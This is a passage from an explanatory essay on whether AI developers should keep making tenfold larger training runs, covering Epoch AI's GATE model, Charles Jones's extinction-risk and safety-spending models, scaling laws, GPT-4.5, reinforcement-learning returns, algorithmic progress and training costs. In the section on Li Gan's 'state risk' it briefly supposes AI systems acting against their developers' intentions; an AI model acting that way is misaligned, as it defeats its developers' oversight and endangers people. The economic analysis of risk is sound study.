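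Epoch AI does not treat the figure as a forecast. In its announcement of *GATE* (2025), it gave a slightly lower default, 20% of world output, and called it unrealistic. With the same settings, the simulated world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI warns that some results may be errors of the numerical optimiser, and recommends changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists.

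### Doubt about where automation stops

In the basic version of GATE, the planner knows T and the gap in advance, so there is no chance of failure to weigh. In an optional add-on, the planner is unsure which of several automation functions is true and assigns each a probability. The functions are the same at first, but all except one level off at some ceiling below 100%. When automation passes a ceiling, the planner rules out that function and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion. The function that reaches 100% is always the true one, though the planner does not know this.

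Potlogea and Ho gave the planner even odds that automation would stop at 30% of tasks or could reach 100%. They also assumed that developers capture only part of the value of their research. Together, these changes cut the optimal level of investment in 2025 from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion.

A 50% chance of failure has so little effect because failure in this version is still very profitable. By the formula behind the table, automating 30% of tasks would raise world output by about half. The planner also knows how much compute it takes to get there. Someone unsure of the compute requirement's order of magnitude has to consider that the next several steps might automate nothing new, a possibility GATE leaves out.

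In the earlier sections, every failed run changed the developers' estimate of the next step's chance of success. The planner in GATE can't tell which of the two functions is correct until automation reaches 30%, because both fit everything observed up to then. Reaching 30% takes about 8 × 10³¹ FLOP, six orders of magnitude more than the largest run of early 2025, and the planner pays for all of it with the odds still at 50%. A small further increase then shows for certain which function is correct.

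### What a private investor would keep

GATE's planner counts the gains to all households, while a firm counts only its own share. GATE represents this difference with an "R&D wedge", which makes the planner act as if research spending were only a fraction as productive as it is. Potlogea and Ho set the fraction at one tenth and found that the wedge alone barely changed the model's investment in 2025.

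That result is weaker evidence than it looks. Research in GATE has steeply diminishing returns, so dividing research spending by ten slows improvements in chips and algorithms by only 28%. More importantly, the wedge applies only to research. When the planner buys chips, it still counts the full value of everything the digital workers produce, including the part that would go to customers, rivals and other businesses.

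As a rough calculation, if justified investment falls in proportion to the share of the gains that investors keep, a 1% share supports about $250 billion a year and a 10% share supports $2.5 trillion. The *GATE* paper starts its simulations with $200 billion a year of spending on computing hardware. This omission could therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the model and reality if investors keep 1%, but most of the difference would still need another explanation if they keep 10%.

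Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why investment in AI is lower than the model recommends. Investors may expect regulation that blocks automation, or taxes on unusually high profits. They may doubt that AI can take over physical work, which requires robots. They may also dislike bets whose odds nobody knows, assume that life will go on as normal, or copy one another. Or they may see that the model is wrong in some important way. Potlogea and Ho can't tell which explanation matters most, but they still treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, leaving aside any harm AI might do.

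In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub is less sure that developers do too little research, because they ignore both the harms and the benefits their work might bring to others. Firms may also overspend to win a market where the winner takes most of the profit. Golub's main technical objection is that GATE holds constant how well people and AI complement each other. But an AI system might start by assisting experts and later replace them, which could change the model's predictions considerably.

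The other outside reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, thinks GATE is too conservative. Greenblatt argues that its "fatal assumptions" amount to ignoring AI systems much faster or more capable than people, which might speed up research or find ways around the limits on chip production. Even the 95th-percentile scenario on the model's website was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median expectation. The model also leaves out the compute that developers use for experiments, which Greenblatt believes is more than they use for either training or running models for useful work.

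The largest training runs in GATE may also hit physical limits. By default, the model caps algorithmic improvement at 10,000-fold, so a run of 10^36.5 effective FLOP needs at least 10^32.5 actual operations. The paper cites an estimate that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Using more compute when running the trained AI could reduce the necessary training run to about 10^30 operations, which is still within that range.

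GATE is most useful for estimating the potential payoff, and its conclusion on that is fairly robust. Developers would gain far more from partial automation alone than they spend, even if they kept only a few percent of its value. But GATE assumes that enough compute will automate every task, so its results are not evidence that the next tenfold increase in compute will succeed.

### When success may be a catastrophe

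The worst outcome in GATE is that the planner wastes some investment. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth.

In the simplest version of the model, a society chooses how many years to use advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of human extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI adds g to consumption and costs δ × v in expected lives, so the society should continue as long as

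v < g/δ

For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. The society therefore reaches a stopping point even if g and δ never change.

Jones sets g at 10% a year. If δ is 1% a year, the society should continue until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility (how quickly extra consumption loses its value), which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion.

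| Risk aversion | Consumption at the stopping point, as a multiple of today's | Years of using AI | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same utility, so people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, they stop once consumption has risen by 57%. If δ is 2% a year instead, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so the society should stop immediately in all three cases. Jones says that both values of δ are made up. The result is useful mainly as a warning that a small change in the estimated risk can change the answer from 40 years to none.

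Curvature also affects the value of the prize, V. With a coefficient of 2 and Jones's other numbers, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Utility is 6 today and can never go above 7. Doubling consumption achieves half of the possible gain, and multiplying it by ten achieves 90%. Even for unlimited wealth, people should accept no more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Earlier examples treated a $100 trillion prize as ten times as good as a $10 trillion one. That is reasonable for a company, but it overstates the value to society of gains as large as the world economy.

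Jones finds an exception if AI also helps people live longer, because the benefit is then in lives rather than consumption, and its value does not shrink as people get richer. Without discounting, a technology that doubled everyone's remaining years would be worth up to a 50% chance of losing them. Large risks can then be acceptable even with high risk aversion.

*The AI Dilemma* considers only a choice between using AI and doing without the growth it would bring. Tom Houlden's extension adds growth from other sources and the option to pause deployment while researchers work on safety. Growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting a high risk, since a society that gives up AI can still grow.

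### Paying to reduce the risk

Society can also spend money to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes AI development as given and calculates how much making it safer would be worth. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth around $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person of about $85,000.

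The baseline assumes a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and one full year's output would eliminate a quarter. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the original risk is 0.5%, the optimal share falls to 8.3%. These calculations count only people alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size raises the baseline share to 29.5%.

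Jones then ran ten million simulations with the uncertain inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, and spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them the best level was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes, so the zero results deserve as much attention as the average.

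GATE's planner would spend about a quarter of the world's output on building AI and nothing on making it safer. In Jones's baseline, which takes the building of AI as given, about a sixth of output would go to safety. Both amounts are so large because GATE's planner weighs today's spending against the value of most human work, and Jones weighs it against the value of human lives. A planner who accepted both models would count safety spending as part of the cost of each larger run, and would therefore stop scaling up sooner than GATE's planner does.

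### Risk per month and risk per step

Jones's first model counts risk per year, but a developer choosing its next training run also needs to know how much risk the run itself adds. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026) separates the two, using a distinction credited to Trammell and Aschenbrenner. "State risk" builds up every month that a system of a given capability is in use, because people have more chances to misuse it and the system has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. "Step risk" comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes, because training a stronger model is itself dangerous.

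Gan writes the risk at any moment as

[h + k × (speed of capability gains)] × e^(−S)

where h is state risk, k is step risk and S is the stock of safety knowledge. If developers take twice as long to reach the next level of capability, they double the state risk on the way and leave the step risk unchanged. But safety researchers also have twice as long to add to S, which lowers both.

If each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar gain in capability, each increase carries a fixed step risk. Waiting 15 months for a run to become ten times cheaper saves money, but it reduces this risk only if researchers use the time to make the step safer. State risk makes waiting dangerous, and it continues even if progress stops for good. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster progress can lower total risk when standing still is unsafe.

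For the main scenario, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe and attributes half of the underlying risk to steps. Step risk alone would then give a 50% chance of catastrophe, or 13% in a milder scenario where the total chance is 25%. These percentages are judgements, and Gan does not present them as estimates. In the main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any gain in capability. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service.

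### Where society should stop

The earlier example, with ten equally likely steps above a failed $1 billion run and a $10 trillion prize, left out harm. Suppose each step also has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs other people $100 trillion, about a year of world output. The expected harm is then $500 billion per step. Suppose also that the developer keeps all the benefits and bears none of the damage, which isolates the effect of harm.

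| Next run | Expected gain | Expected gain minus harm | Worth it for the developer? | Worth it for society? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 trillion | $500 billion | Yes | Yes |
| $100 billion | $1.1 trillion | $610 billion | Yes | Yes |
| $1 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $750 billion | Yes | No |
| $10 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $930 billion | No | No |

The developer should stop after the $1 trillion run, but society would want it to stop after the $100 billion run. If the chance of catastrophe is above 1% per step, even the $10 billion run is bad for society.

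In reality, the developer would capture only a small share of the benefits. If it keeps a tenth of them, the total benefit to society is $100 trillion. With no risk of catastrophe, a $10 trillion run would then be worthwhile for society but not for the developer. A very small risk of extinction would make that run a bad investment for society too. Jones values the rest of an average American's life at 180 years of consumption. The world consumes about $80 trillion a year, so by the same ratio extinction would cost about $14,000 trillion. If the risk per step is above 0.03%, the $10 trillion run is no longer worthwhile for society. If it is above about 0.075%, or 1 in 1,300, none of the runs is worthwhile.

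The risks in Gan's scenarios are far above that level. If the step risk were spread over three tenfold steps, it would be about 21% per step in the main scenario and 5% in the milder one. Someone who believes either figure should want developers to stop now, or to make the next step much safer first, almost regardless of that step's chance of success. Developers should go further than they would choose to, however, in the view of someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000.

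The developer's own expected loss from extinction would hardly deter it from a $10 billion training run with an expected gain of $1 trillion. Extinction would wipe out its shareholders too, but for a company worth $5 trillion, a 0.075% chance of losing everything has an expected cost of less than $4 billion.

Jones ends the 2025 paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. In the example with $500 billion of expected harm per step, the $1 trillion run returns the developer only 1.25 times its cost. A tax that raised compute prices by slightly more than 25% would make that run unprofitable, but the two smaller runs would still return many times their cost.

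## Measured gains from tenfold more compute

Most of the calculations so far depend on the value of transformative AI, which nobody can measure because no training run has produced it. Developers can measure how much a model improves with more training compute, and how much more customers pay for the improved model. These sales affect the stopping point because they reduce what a developer loses when a run doesn't produce transformative AI.

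### Scaling laws

Language models spend most of their early training, called pretraining, predicting the next token in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers score these predictions. For example, they give the model the words "I really like", look up the probability it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average over many tokens is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

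The best-known scaling law for predicting the loss of a run comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the unavoidable part of the loss. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and the best use of extra compute is to raise N and D by roughly the same factor.

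Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula predicts a loss of 1.94. With ten times the compute, the parameter and token counts each grow 3.2-fold and the predicted loss falls by 0.07, to about 1.86. The next tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.05.

It is hard to tell how useful a 0.07 drop in loss is, because the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. The few tokens that determine whether a proof is correct hardly affect the average. The formula also doesn't predict which skills a model will have at a given loss.

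Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still considers loss the best guide to progress. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the losses of 13 OpenAI models on code from the company's own codebase. The main figures, listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. But nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Yudkowsky pointed out in a reply reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A developer can forecast the loss of a $10 billion run quite well without knowing whether the model will be worth that much.

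Models with the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

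### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after pretraining it with about ten times the compute used for GPT-4. It is the clearest public example of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute with little else changed.

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o. Willison reports in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* that its rate of made-up answers on a test of short factual questions was 37%, compared with 62% for GPT-4o. It scored 45% on a set of programming exercises, compared with 23% for GPT-4o, but o3-mini, a small model with reasoning training, scored 60%. On Anthropic's index, GPT-4.5 scored 137, ten points above GPT-4o and 12 below o3. Claude Sonnet also gained ten points between versions 3.5 and 3.7, in about eight months and with almost no change in its pretraining loss.

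At launch, OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as very large and more expensive than GPT-4o, and said it was considering whether to keep offering the model to developers. Its next flagship, GPT-5, probably used less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that reasoning training let developers cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustrative example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind of post-training performs no better than one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more time, data and experiments than it could manage while competitors were catching up.

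Tenfold more compute did improve GPT-4.5's test scores, although many people took the model as a sign that pretraining had stopped working. But OpenAI had found that reasoning training could produce a larger improvement at much lower cost. GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training, and OpenAI never released a version that did, so nobody outside the company knows how well the model would have responded to it.

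OpenAI's pretraining losses changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards (Don't Worry About the Vase). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The leading explanation, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, once it fixed the problem, could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused compute at the same time.

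OpenAI did not publish the compute behind these losses, which would otherwise be the best available evidence of the gain from tenfold more compute. Raschka asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. The test data is also a small sample of code, and gains in measured abilities have not sped up nearly as much as the fall in loss.

### Tenfold more reinforcement learning

In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, used charts OpenAI had published for its reasoning models to estimate how much additional RL compute improves performance. The charts show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Letting a model think for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. Tenfold more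 RL compute therefore raised the score about as much as letting the model think three times as long.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each numbered generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times as much thinking gives a similar improvement, and Ord estimated that achieving it through RL would take about a million times as much RL compute. By these estimates, using ten times as much RL compute is equivalent to using only about 2.2 times as much pretraining compute.

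Scaling up RL was still a good use of compute at first, because RL made up so little of the total. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two are equal, as xAI suggested they were for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. If Ord's exchange rate holds throughout, adding compute to RL yields more than adding the same amount to pretraining only while RL uses less than a third as much compute as pretraining.

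Epoch AI judged that tripling compute for the new kind of training done after pretraining was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, whereas Ord's figures imply that it is only as useful as multiplying pretraining compute by 1.4. They probably disagree partly about whether to count gains from longer thinking as gains from training. Ord attributes most of the first jump in reasoning models' performance to longer thinking, which the developer pays for every time somebody uses the model.

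Progress in 2026 was faster than before, contrary to Ord's forecast that progress from training compute would slow down as cheap RL ran out. His exchange rate may still have been right for the methods of 2025. He based it on a few charts with no numbers on the compute axis, mostly for one kind of mathematics test. Researchers have since had a year to get more out of the same RL compute.

### What an order of magnitude of effective compute buys

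In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that once AI is about as good as the best human professionals, ten times as much effective compute would let a developer run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better at its work. The standard deviation here is that of ability among people in the same profession.

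In a profession of two million people, someone two standard deviations above the median ranks around 50,000th. An improvement of 1.2 standard deviations would lift that person to about 1,400th. Greenblatt also gives a simpler version in which each order of magnitude improves an AI's rank 20-fold, but thinks it understates progress beyond the human range.

The estimate of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute comes mainly from exams. GPT-4 scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher than GPT-3.5 on the SAT, 1.2 higher on the LSAT and 1.4 higher on the verbal part of the GRE. Greenblatt estimates that the two models differ by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude in effective compute. Three successive OpenAI reasoning models also improved by about one standard deviation each in competitive programming. Other comparisons, with the Go program AlphaGo Zero and with human brain size, suggest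 two to six standard deviations. Greenblatt describes the error bars as huge.

The extra copies and speed depend on better algorithms. With unchanged methods, ten times as much training compute produces a model with about three times as many parameters. That model takes about three times as much compute to run, so all of the gain has to come from higher quality.

METR's time horizon is a more concrete measure. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. It doubles about every 3.6 months. It previously doubled every seven months, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

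METR plots time horizons against dates, which can be roughly converted to compute. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, or one order of magnitude every 12 months. The time horizon doubled every seven months, so it roughly tripled with each order of magnitude. If effective compute has since grown twice as fast, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic's recent progress, an order of magnitude takes six months. With the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, it again roughly triples per order of magnitude.

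At that rate, going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about four more orders of magnitude of effective compute. The conversion combines one company's pace with the best results from any company, so it could easily be off by an order of magnitude or more. A model that completes half of all well-defined year-long software tasks might still not transform the economy.

### Separating algorithms from compute

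Most of these gains did not come from larger runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combined results from many tests into one scale of ability, then measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level was falling. It estimated that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year, compared with three times in many earlier estimates.

Estimates like this depend on which models set the starting point. If one developer spends an enormous amount on a poorly designed run, the next model to match its ability will look like rapid progress, even if better-run companies could have done the same a year earlier. Including such models as starting points raises the estimate.

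Anthropic has since given stronger evidence from inside a leading company. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A reply to that post suggests that the company's largest models may have used more.

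GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2022 and 2023, so a 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP used five times as much, an increase of 0.7 orders of magnitude. Three years of algorithmic progress at sixfold a year adds another 2.3 orders of magnitude, so algorithms account for at least three-quarters of the growth in effective compute between the two models. If algorithms improved only threefold a year, their share is about two-thirds.

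What counts as algorithmic progress includes better data as well as new algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they raised efficiency 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. The experiment covered only public methods and pretraining, with runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, so it left out reasoning training and anything that works only at large scale.

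Some improvements depend heavily on scale. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that its advantage grows with the size of the training run. If a method saves little compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and a great deal at 10²⁵, the gain comes from both the method and the larger scale. Patel and Han add that better designs may have helped mainly by making larger runs possible, since huge networks tend to become unstable or run out of memory.

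Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* to show how to correct for this. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. To leave out the effect of scale, the company would repeat the comparison with a model trained using the 2026 methods but only 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives a 2.5-fold gain in this example. Davidson thinks the correction is usually small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their runs do not grow much in that time.

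### The compute behind better algorithms

Even if algorithms account for most of the progress, compute still matters, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. Anthropic writes that large-scale research progress depends mostly on how many experiments researchers can run and how fast. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research in the same article that credits algorithms with most of the gains.

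Labs have spent in line with that view. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments and final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. In the same period, the final training run for its flagship model got smaller. Training runs are a small part of Anthropic's compute spending too. At the price Cotra forecast for 2025, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $26 million. Even at ten times that price, such a run would cost less than 3% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

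Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's to weigh experiments against the people and AI systems that design them. The speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same labour, ten times the compute makes research 2.8 times as fast. METR had credited AI with 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute Anthropic bought to make use of its faster researchers.

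The objection is therefore about half right. By this formula, algorithms would keep improving if research compute stopped growing, because existing computers would still run experiments. But progress would be slower than it is now, and slower still if good ideas became harder to find. Davidson's and Greenblatt's work both allow for such diminishing returns, which the formula leaves out.

A developer can spend money on a larger final run or on experiments. Suppose its last run cost $500 million, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and it spends $9 billion a year on research compute. A run ten times as large costs $4.5 billion more and adds one order of magnitude of effective compute. If the developer spends the $4.5 billion on experiments instead, research compute rises by half and progress becomes 20% faster. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, the speedup adds only 0.16 orders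 of magnitude.

The larger run appears to cost about a sixth as much per order of magnitude as better algorithms, but its advantage lasts for only one model. The developer would have to pay another $4.5 billion to give the next model the same advantage, while a better algorithm helps every later model. After about six models, the two approaches cost the same per order of magnitude. Better algorithms also tend to make models cheaper to run, which may matter most to a company with hundreds of millions of users. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic have been reluctant to take tenfold steps that look affordable.

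The cost of experiments also weakens the case for waiting, because a developer that waits for cheaper training still has to fund some of the research that makes it cheaper, or rely on rivals to do so.

### Whether value rises faster than cost

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known argument for continuing to scale in *Three Observations*, an essay from February 2025. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

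The last observation matters most here. The return per dollar falls if each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the resulting model's value by less than ten, as in nearly every example so far, and stays the same if the multiple is exactly ten. Under Altman's claim, the multiple grows with each step, so it would eventually pass ten, and each run after that would be a better investment than the last. A developer would then have no financial reason to stop until it ran out of money, chips or electricity.

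Altman's claim about intelligence has reasonable support. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Effective compute has been growing exponentially, so a logarithmic relationship between compute and capability would produce a straight line. But the people who build such an index decide what counts as an equal step, so the same progress could appear as a curve on a different scale.

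There is much less evidence on value. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported in January 2026 that annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. The company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts over the same period. Revenue and compute both rose about tenfold, as they would if returns to compute were constant. But much of the revenue growth came from signing up more users, and most of the computing capacity was not used to train flagship models. OpenAI could have produced the same figures by selling a slightly better product to ten times as many people.

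GPT-4.5 counts against Altman's claim. It used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and OpenAI wasn't sure it was worth selling. Falling prices are also a problem. Altman himself cites a drop of about 150-fold in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Users captured most of that gain, which is good for society but doesn't repay developers. Late in 2026, Radar Digital reported that OpenAI's revenue was stagnant and that the company was forecast to burn $45 billion in cash.

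The best argument in Altman's favour is that in some kinds of work a small advantage is worth a great deal. Greenblatt thinks the best researchers at an AI company achieve far more than the median researcher with the same computers. If AI sells mostly into work like that, one more standard deviation of ability could be worth more than ten times as much, though in customer service it almost certainly isn't. In GATE, which averages over all tasks, output grows less than fivefold per step until people are no longer needed. Altman also runs a company that has to persuade investors to pay for the next step, so it makes sense to demand more evidence than the essay gives.

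### Sales and the stopping point

Companies don't report revenue for each model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, illustrated the returns with round numbers in a 2025 interview. His hypothetical company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. That year it also spends $1 billion training a second model, which earns $2 billion in 2025. It then spends $10 billion on a third. The company's losses grow every year, although each model earns twice what it cost to train.

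Only part of that revenue helps recover the cost of a training run. The rest covers the computers that serve customers and replaces what the developer would have earned by continuing to sell the old model. The replaced revenue may be small, since rivals can soon offer the old model's abilities at a tenth of the price. For the same reason, the developer has only about a year to earn most of the revenue from a new model.

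The table shows what happens to a $10 trillion run when the remaining income covers a given share of its cost. The last column applies to runs of any size if the share and the chance of success stay about the same.

| Share of the cost that sales cover | Net cost of a $10 trillion run | Increase in the stopping point, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 trillion | 0 |
| 50% | $5 trillion | 0.3 |
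| 90% | $1 trillion | 1 |
| 99% | $100 billion | 2 |

In the standard example, with a $10 trillion prize and ten equally likely steps, the $10 trillion run has an expected gain of $1.4 trillion, so it is worthwhile only if sales cover more than 86% of its cost. If sales covered half, the developer would save $5 trillion but would still do better to stop at the $1 trillion run.

The share will probably change from step to step. Suppose that a $1 billion run earns $2 billion after running costs, and that each tenfold step multiplies this income by five, slightly more than in GATE. Income then covers the full cost of the $10 billion run, 50% of the $100 billion run, 25% of the $1 trillion run and about 13% of the $10 trillion run. The marginal return on the $1 trillion run rises from 1.25 to 1.67, but the return on the $10 trillion run is still only 0.16.

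If income grew tenfold with each step, as in Amodei's example, every run would pay for itself twice over. That cannot continue for long without transformative AI, because a $10 trillion run would have to bring in $20 trillion, about a fifth of world output. Cotra guessed that models short of transformative AI could automate or greatly speed up over 5% of economically valuable work. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and 5% of that is $2.5 trillion. A single developer that kept a fifth of it would receive $500 billion a year. That would cover a $100 billion run or perhaps half of a $1 trillion run, but only a small part of a $10 trillion run.

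Sales matter most to developers who doubt that transformative AI is close. Someone who gives each tenfold increase in compute only a 0.5% chance of producing it, as the superforecasters seem to, would value that chance at $50 billion if the prize is worth $10 trillion. Without sales, that person should stop after the $10 billion run. If sales cover more than half the cost of the $100 billion run, the same person should fund it too, mainly as an ordinary product with a small chance of a much larger payoff.

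## What companies have spent and what it implies

As far as outsiders know, no company has yet spent $1 billion, the starting point in the standard example, on a single training run. But companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI hardware. How close developers look to the stopping point depends on which of these amounts we compare with it.

### The largest runs since GPT-3

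| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | $3 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $50 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ | $400 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million |

The cost of Grok 4 is the best documented. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, the usual unit for comparing AI hardware, at a rental price of about $2 an hour, or about $490 million in total. A second calculation, based on the chips' loss of value during the run and the price of electricity, gives the same total. Both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement doesn't confirm that number, and xAI's public statements about it were vague.

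The other costs are rougher estimates. GPT-3's cost in the table is based on AlphaStar's price per operation. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's data and finds that the cost of the largest training run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4, which implies that GPT-4 cost about $50 million.

Even the FLOP figures can be several times too high or too low. When a developer publishes nothing useful, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Its list gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But for a separate cost estimate, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI ran 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges implies about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. The larger figure better fits the usual description of GPT-4.5 as a tenfold step up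 from GPT-4.

Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much training compute as GPT-3 and cost about 160 times as much. Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run of 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2025. Grok 4 cost half that, and each dollar bought about a quarter as much compute as she expected, so the run used about an eighth of the compute she forecast. Her five-year forecast was off by less than an order of magnitude.

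Much less information is public about training runs after Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed as the largest known run in mid-2026. Epoch AI had extrapolated that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Companies disclose too little to check the projection, but Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models stayed below that level is evidence against it.

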